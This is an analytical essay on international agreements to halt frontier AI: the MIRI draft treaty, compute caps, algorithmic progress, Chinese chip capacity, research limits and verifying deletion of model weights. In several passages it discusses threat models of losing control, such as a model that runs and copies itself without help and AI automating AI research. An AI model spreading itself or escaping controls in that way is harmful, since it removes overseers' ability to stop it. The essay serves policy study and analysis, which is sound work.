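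Members would therefore have to act outside the Council, beginning with measures such as sanctions. The draft also permits cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Any member with credible evidence could act, but it would have to explain its action publicly. The others would agree in advance not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. The authors spell this out because they think clear threats deter better and are harder to abuse.

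The cited precedents for such attacks include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. The draft doesn't explain how the United States could bomb a Chinese data centre, or China an American one, without risking a nuclear war. The threat of attack is more believable against weaker countries, which may see the agreement as a way for two great powers to police everyone else.

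Scher and colleagues accept that neither power was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable in any other field. They also suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a hotline and advance notice of large training runs. Governments frightened enough to sign would plausibly also accept inspections they would refuse today. But they could become less frightened later, or one could decide it knew how to build superintelligence safely.

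Some people in AI safety would prefer a slow, supervised build-up of AI to a halt, and they object that the agreement has no clear exit plan. They worry that the agreement could collapse at some point over several decades, and that until then it would hold back safety research by denying researchers more capable models to study. The draft does let the technical body approve larger training runs for safety evaluations. The authors also suggest conditions for ending the halt, including years of success in alignment research and a global AI project under international monitoring. They leave the details to future leaders and outline in one sentence how the world would then build superintelligence safely.

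The MIRI draft is designed to make leaving difficult. It has no end date and requires 12 months' notice, whereas START I, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats as perhaps the closest precedent, ran for 15 years with the option of a five-year extension and required six months' notice. A country leaving the MIRI agreement would have to give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A superpower that had decided to race for superintelligence would be unlikely to do so before leaving. Other members could still attack a country that left and resumed dangerous work. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger safeguard, switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters, but they left it out of the draft.

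## What could make limits on computing power stop working?

A limit on training would weaken over time even if every country kept to it, because algorithmic progress lets developers legally train better models each year.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The compute needed has to fall by a factor of 100 before a developer can reach the capability without breaking the rule. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, this takes log 100 / log *r* years. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, a factor of 3, it takes about 4.2 years. At the fastest, his colleague Scher's estimate of 60, it takes about 1.1 years. After the same period again, 10^22 FLOP would be enough, which 16 H100s could perform in about a week.

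Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published some evidence on this in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, credits rapid algorithmic progress and considers training compute a poor guide to what a model can do.

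This strengthens Barnett's claim that thresholds go out of date. It also counts against the 10^26 reporting threshold he supported in 2024, though he asked for regular revisions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, now says that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models. The company has recommended 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

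It is less clear how much the disclosure hurts the MIRI agreement, which has a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP would use 50 times that much, and training it would take 10,000 H100s about 58 days at full speed. Intelligence agencies can probably find a cluster of that size. But many of the Claude models took considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 1,000 H100s for 116 days, and Scher and colleagues were unsure whether agencies could find a cluster that small. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

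It is harder to say whether algorithmic progress is also speeding up. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text during pretraining, the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If better algorithms caused most of this, 4.2 years would look far too long. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. Radar Digital also reports that measures of capability did not speed up as much.

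### Would a shortage of chips slow the research?

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a limit on chips might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines the limit. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett tried to measure how much compute they need.

He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Both were among the best open models when they came out, and their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, he estimated the compute for every model in the original paper's experiments and added up the results. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips.

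The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in 2017, on one machine with eight chips. Multi-token prediction, a 2024 method in which a model learns to predict several words ahead, took almost 10,000 times as much. Nine of the 36 methods used a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these nine are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers can test them without training a whole model. The tests may still need many chips. ZeRO, which divides the contents of a model's memory among chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

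With those nine excluded, the FLOP used to develop an innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computing performance per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips do not explain the growth.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have fit under various caps. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s at full speed would perform in about three days. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The count may even overstate the caps' effect, because researchers could have run their chips for longer or designed experiments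 that needed less compute.

But the eight newest innovations, all from 2024, used more compute than GPT-2, so the first cap would have blocked every one as their inventors carried them out. The result for eight H100s rests on less data, since Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the innovations, none of them from 2024. If a government had imposed both caps together, only about a third of the innovations would have been possible, by the figures in his table.

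Barnett recognises the trend. If it continues to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, and the median among innovations that use non-negligible compute will need 10^24 FLOP. Caps at those levels might then slow research, although they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. The 10^24 FLOP figure happens to match the cap in the MIRI draft, but the draft limits a single training run, whereas Barnett adds up the compute for all the experiments in a paper.

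The study has other gaps, most of which Barnett points out himself. Papers seldom report failed experiments, so developing an innovation takes more computing power than he estimates, perhaps much more. He could not see what OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic had developed in private. He also left out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions. That omission matters more now. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

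Barnett thinks strict caps could also push researchers towards innovations that take little computing power to develop and are most useful for small training runs. If so, limiting chips without limiting research could speed up the kind of progress that makes small, unmonitored clusters dangerous.

### China's chips

Barnett also concludes from the study that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states already have enough chips for the experiments.

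*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Using satellite images of cooling equipment and estimates of chip sales, Cottier and Bye estimate that the site's working chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity.

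These estimates support Barnett's view that China has enough hardware for research. This one site could give 81 teams 1,000 H100s each, the number he projects for 2028. At full speed, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks, more computation than it took to train most of the 2026 Claude models.

Yet Chinese models still trail American ones. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that they may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls. If one Chinese site could train a model of that size within weeks, a shortage of chips for the final training run can't be the whole explanation. Chinese developers may be unable to run as many experiments, including the failed ones missing from Barnett's data, which would weaken his conclusion. Or American companies may be better at keeping their methods secret, which would not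 affect it. Huawei's site also probably serves many customers, so no single developer is likely to have all of it.

The compute gap more clearly supports another of Barnett's views, that a few countries can control the supply of chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they think export controls limit Huawei's most important ways of catching up. At least so far, the gap also eases the worry that controls would lead China to build a chip industry too large to monitor.

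### Limits on research

Barnett doubts that a limit on chips would slow research enough, so he wants to limit some of the research too. In *The Closing Window* he says governments would probably need a limit on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Ideally it would cover only work that makes AI more capable in general. He accepts that this would delay benefits as well as risks.

It would be hard to decide what to ban. Byte-pair encoding, a way of breaking text into pieces, is one of the 36 innovations, and it came from research on machine translation. Another came from a 2014 paper on making graphics chips run faster, published three years before the Transformer. A narrow ban on frontier AI research would not have covered either, and a ban broad enough to include them would also have covered much of ordinary computer science. Enforcement might be easier than these examples suggest,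 because 29 of the 36 came from industry, where a government would know which employers to watch.

Researchers could also move to a country that doesn't cooperate. A government might refuse to let foreign inspectors into its classified programmes, and then it could not prove that it had no secret AI project, even if that were true. Barnett replies that few people can advance frontier AI, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

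That answer fails if AI systems can do the research themselves, as Barnett acknowledges. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, a figure from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the assessment is right, limits aimed at human researchers are already becoming somewhat less effective.

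Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra research labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of compute. Davidson concludes that this rules out the strongest claims that experiments are the bottleneck, which fits Barnett's finding about caps. But some algorithms may help only at larger training scales. If many do, a cap on training would slow research more than Barnett's study implies.

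### Fifteen ways to lose the option

*The Closing Window* lists 15 "pathways" by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, including algorithmic progress. Barnett sorts them into four groups and judges how easy each pathway would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
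| Training thresholds | Algorithms keep improving; a new approach needs far less training compute | Distributed training; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run and copy itself without help | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries, or the United States and China go to war | AI companies gain influence; states refuse verification; states won't enforce the rules |

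Distributed training, in which one model is trained on chips at several sites, could weaken thresholds that are based on large clusters. According to MIRI, Barnett's colleague Robi Rahman has studied that problem separately.

Barnett also marks which pathways cause or worsen others, and some of these links form loops. If governments lose track of many chips, they will be less willing to trust an agreement and let inspectors in, and without inspections the chips become even harder to track. Public dependence on AI gives the companies more influence, which they can use to encourage further dependence. In the most worrying loop, a model that can do AI research makes limits on research harder to enforce. Algorithms then improve faster, and someone trains another dangerous model with less compute.

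These links are plausible, but Barnett doesn't estimate how strong they are or how likely any pathway is. His ratings of reversibility can also be misleading. Algorithmic progress can't be undone, but a government loses control only when dangerous training fits on hardware it can't monitor, and when that happens depends on how fast algorithms improve.

### Why nobody could prove that a model was gone

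The limits would fail much more definitely if a developer trained a dangerous model, because a rival government could not be sure that the developer had deleted every copy of the weights. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single hard drive, and developers regularly save extra copies during training in case something fails.

A company could hide copies of a model from the inspectors who watch it delete the others. Tamper-proof records of the training would help, but they might not be enough, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct a model from physical traces that leak out of a chip. The developer would find this much easier than an outsider would, because it controls the building.

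Barnett would therefore have governments monitor the developer's inference and watch for anyone taking the weights out, though someone might already have taken them. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few people, governments might still stop the weights from spreading. If thousands of people had downloaded a model that ran on a few chips, controlling it would be effectively impossible. For a model that could spread by itself, Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics. He thinks even these measures might fail.

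Barnett's argument depends on dangerous models needing little computing power to run. He accepts that if a model became dangerous only when it computed for a very long time before answering, it might be usable only in big data centres, which governments could already be monitoring. A hidden copy would then be much less of a threat.

### Acting before the danger is visible

Barnett advises governments to act early because they may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it. For instance, nobody knows how to tell whether a system could drive dangerous AI research by itself, so a government that waits for a clear sign may not get one until such a system already exists.

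It is hard to see what would show this advice to be wrong. If governments wait and nothing terrible happens, Barnett can say they were lucky, or that they passed the point of no return without noticing. The same reasoning would have supported acting in 2020 and could still support it in 2040. Naming a year, or a number of untracked chips, by which he expected control to be lost would make the advice easier to test. He says nobody understands AI development well enough to do this, which may well be true, but it leaves governments unable to tell whether they are acting too early.

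Some of the underlying claims can be tested, though. Waiting would be safer if someone invented a reliable way to verify deletion, or if algorithmic progress slowed to well below a factor of three a year. The late-2026 evidence on algorithms and automated research mostly suggests that such a slowdown isn't happening.

The advice is also a kind of insurance, so the absence of a disaster would not prove it wrong. But a government would need to know how great a burden the measures impose and have some idea of the risk. The burden of tracking chips is probably modest, and a government could stop doing it if the danger turned out to be small. Limits on research would impose a far greater burden, and lifting them after ten years would not undo the delay to medicines and other discoveries.
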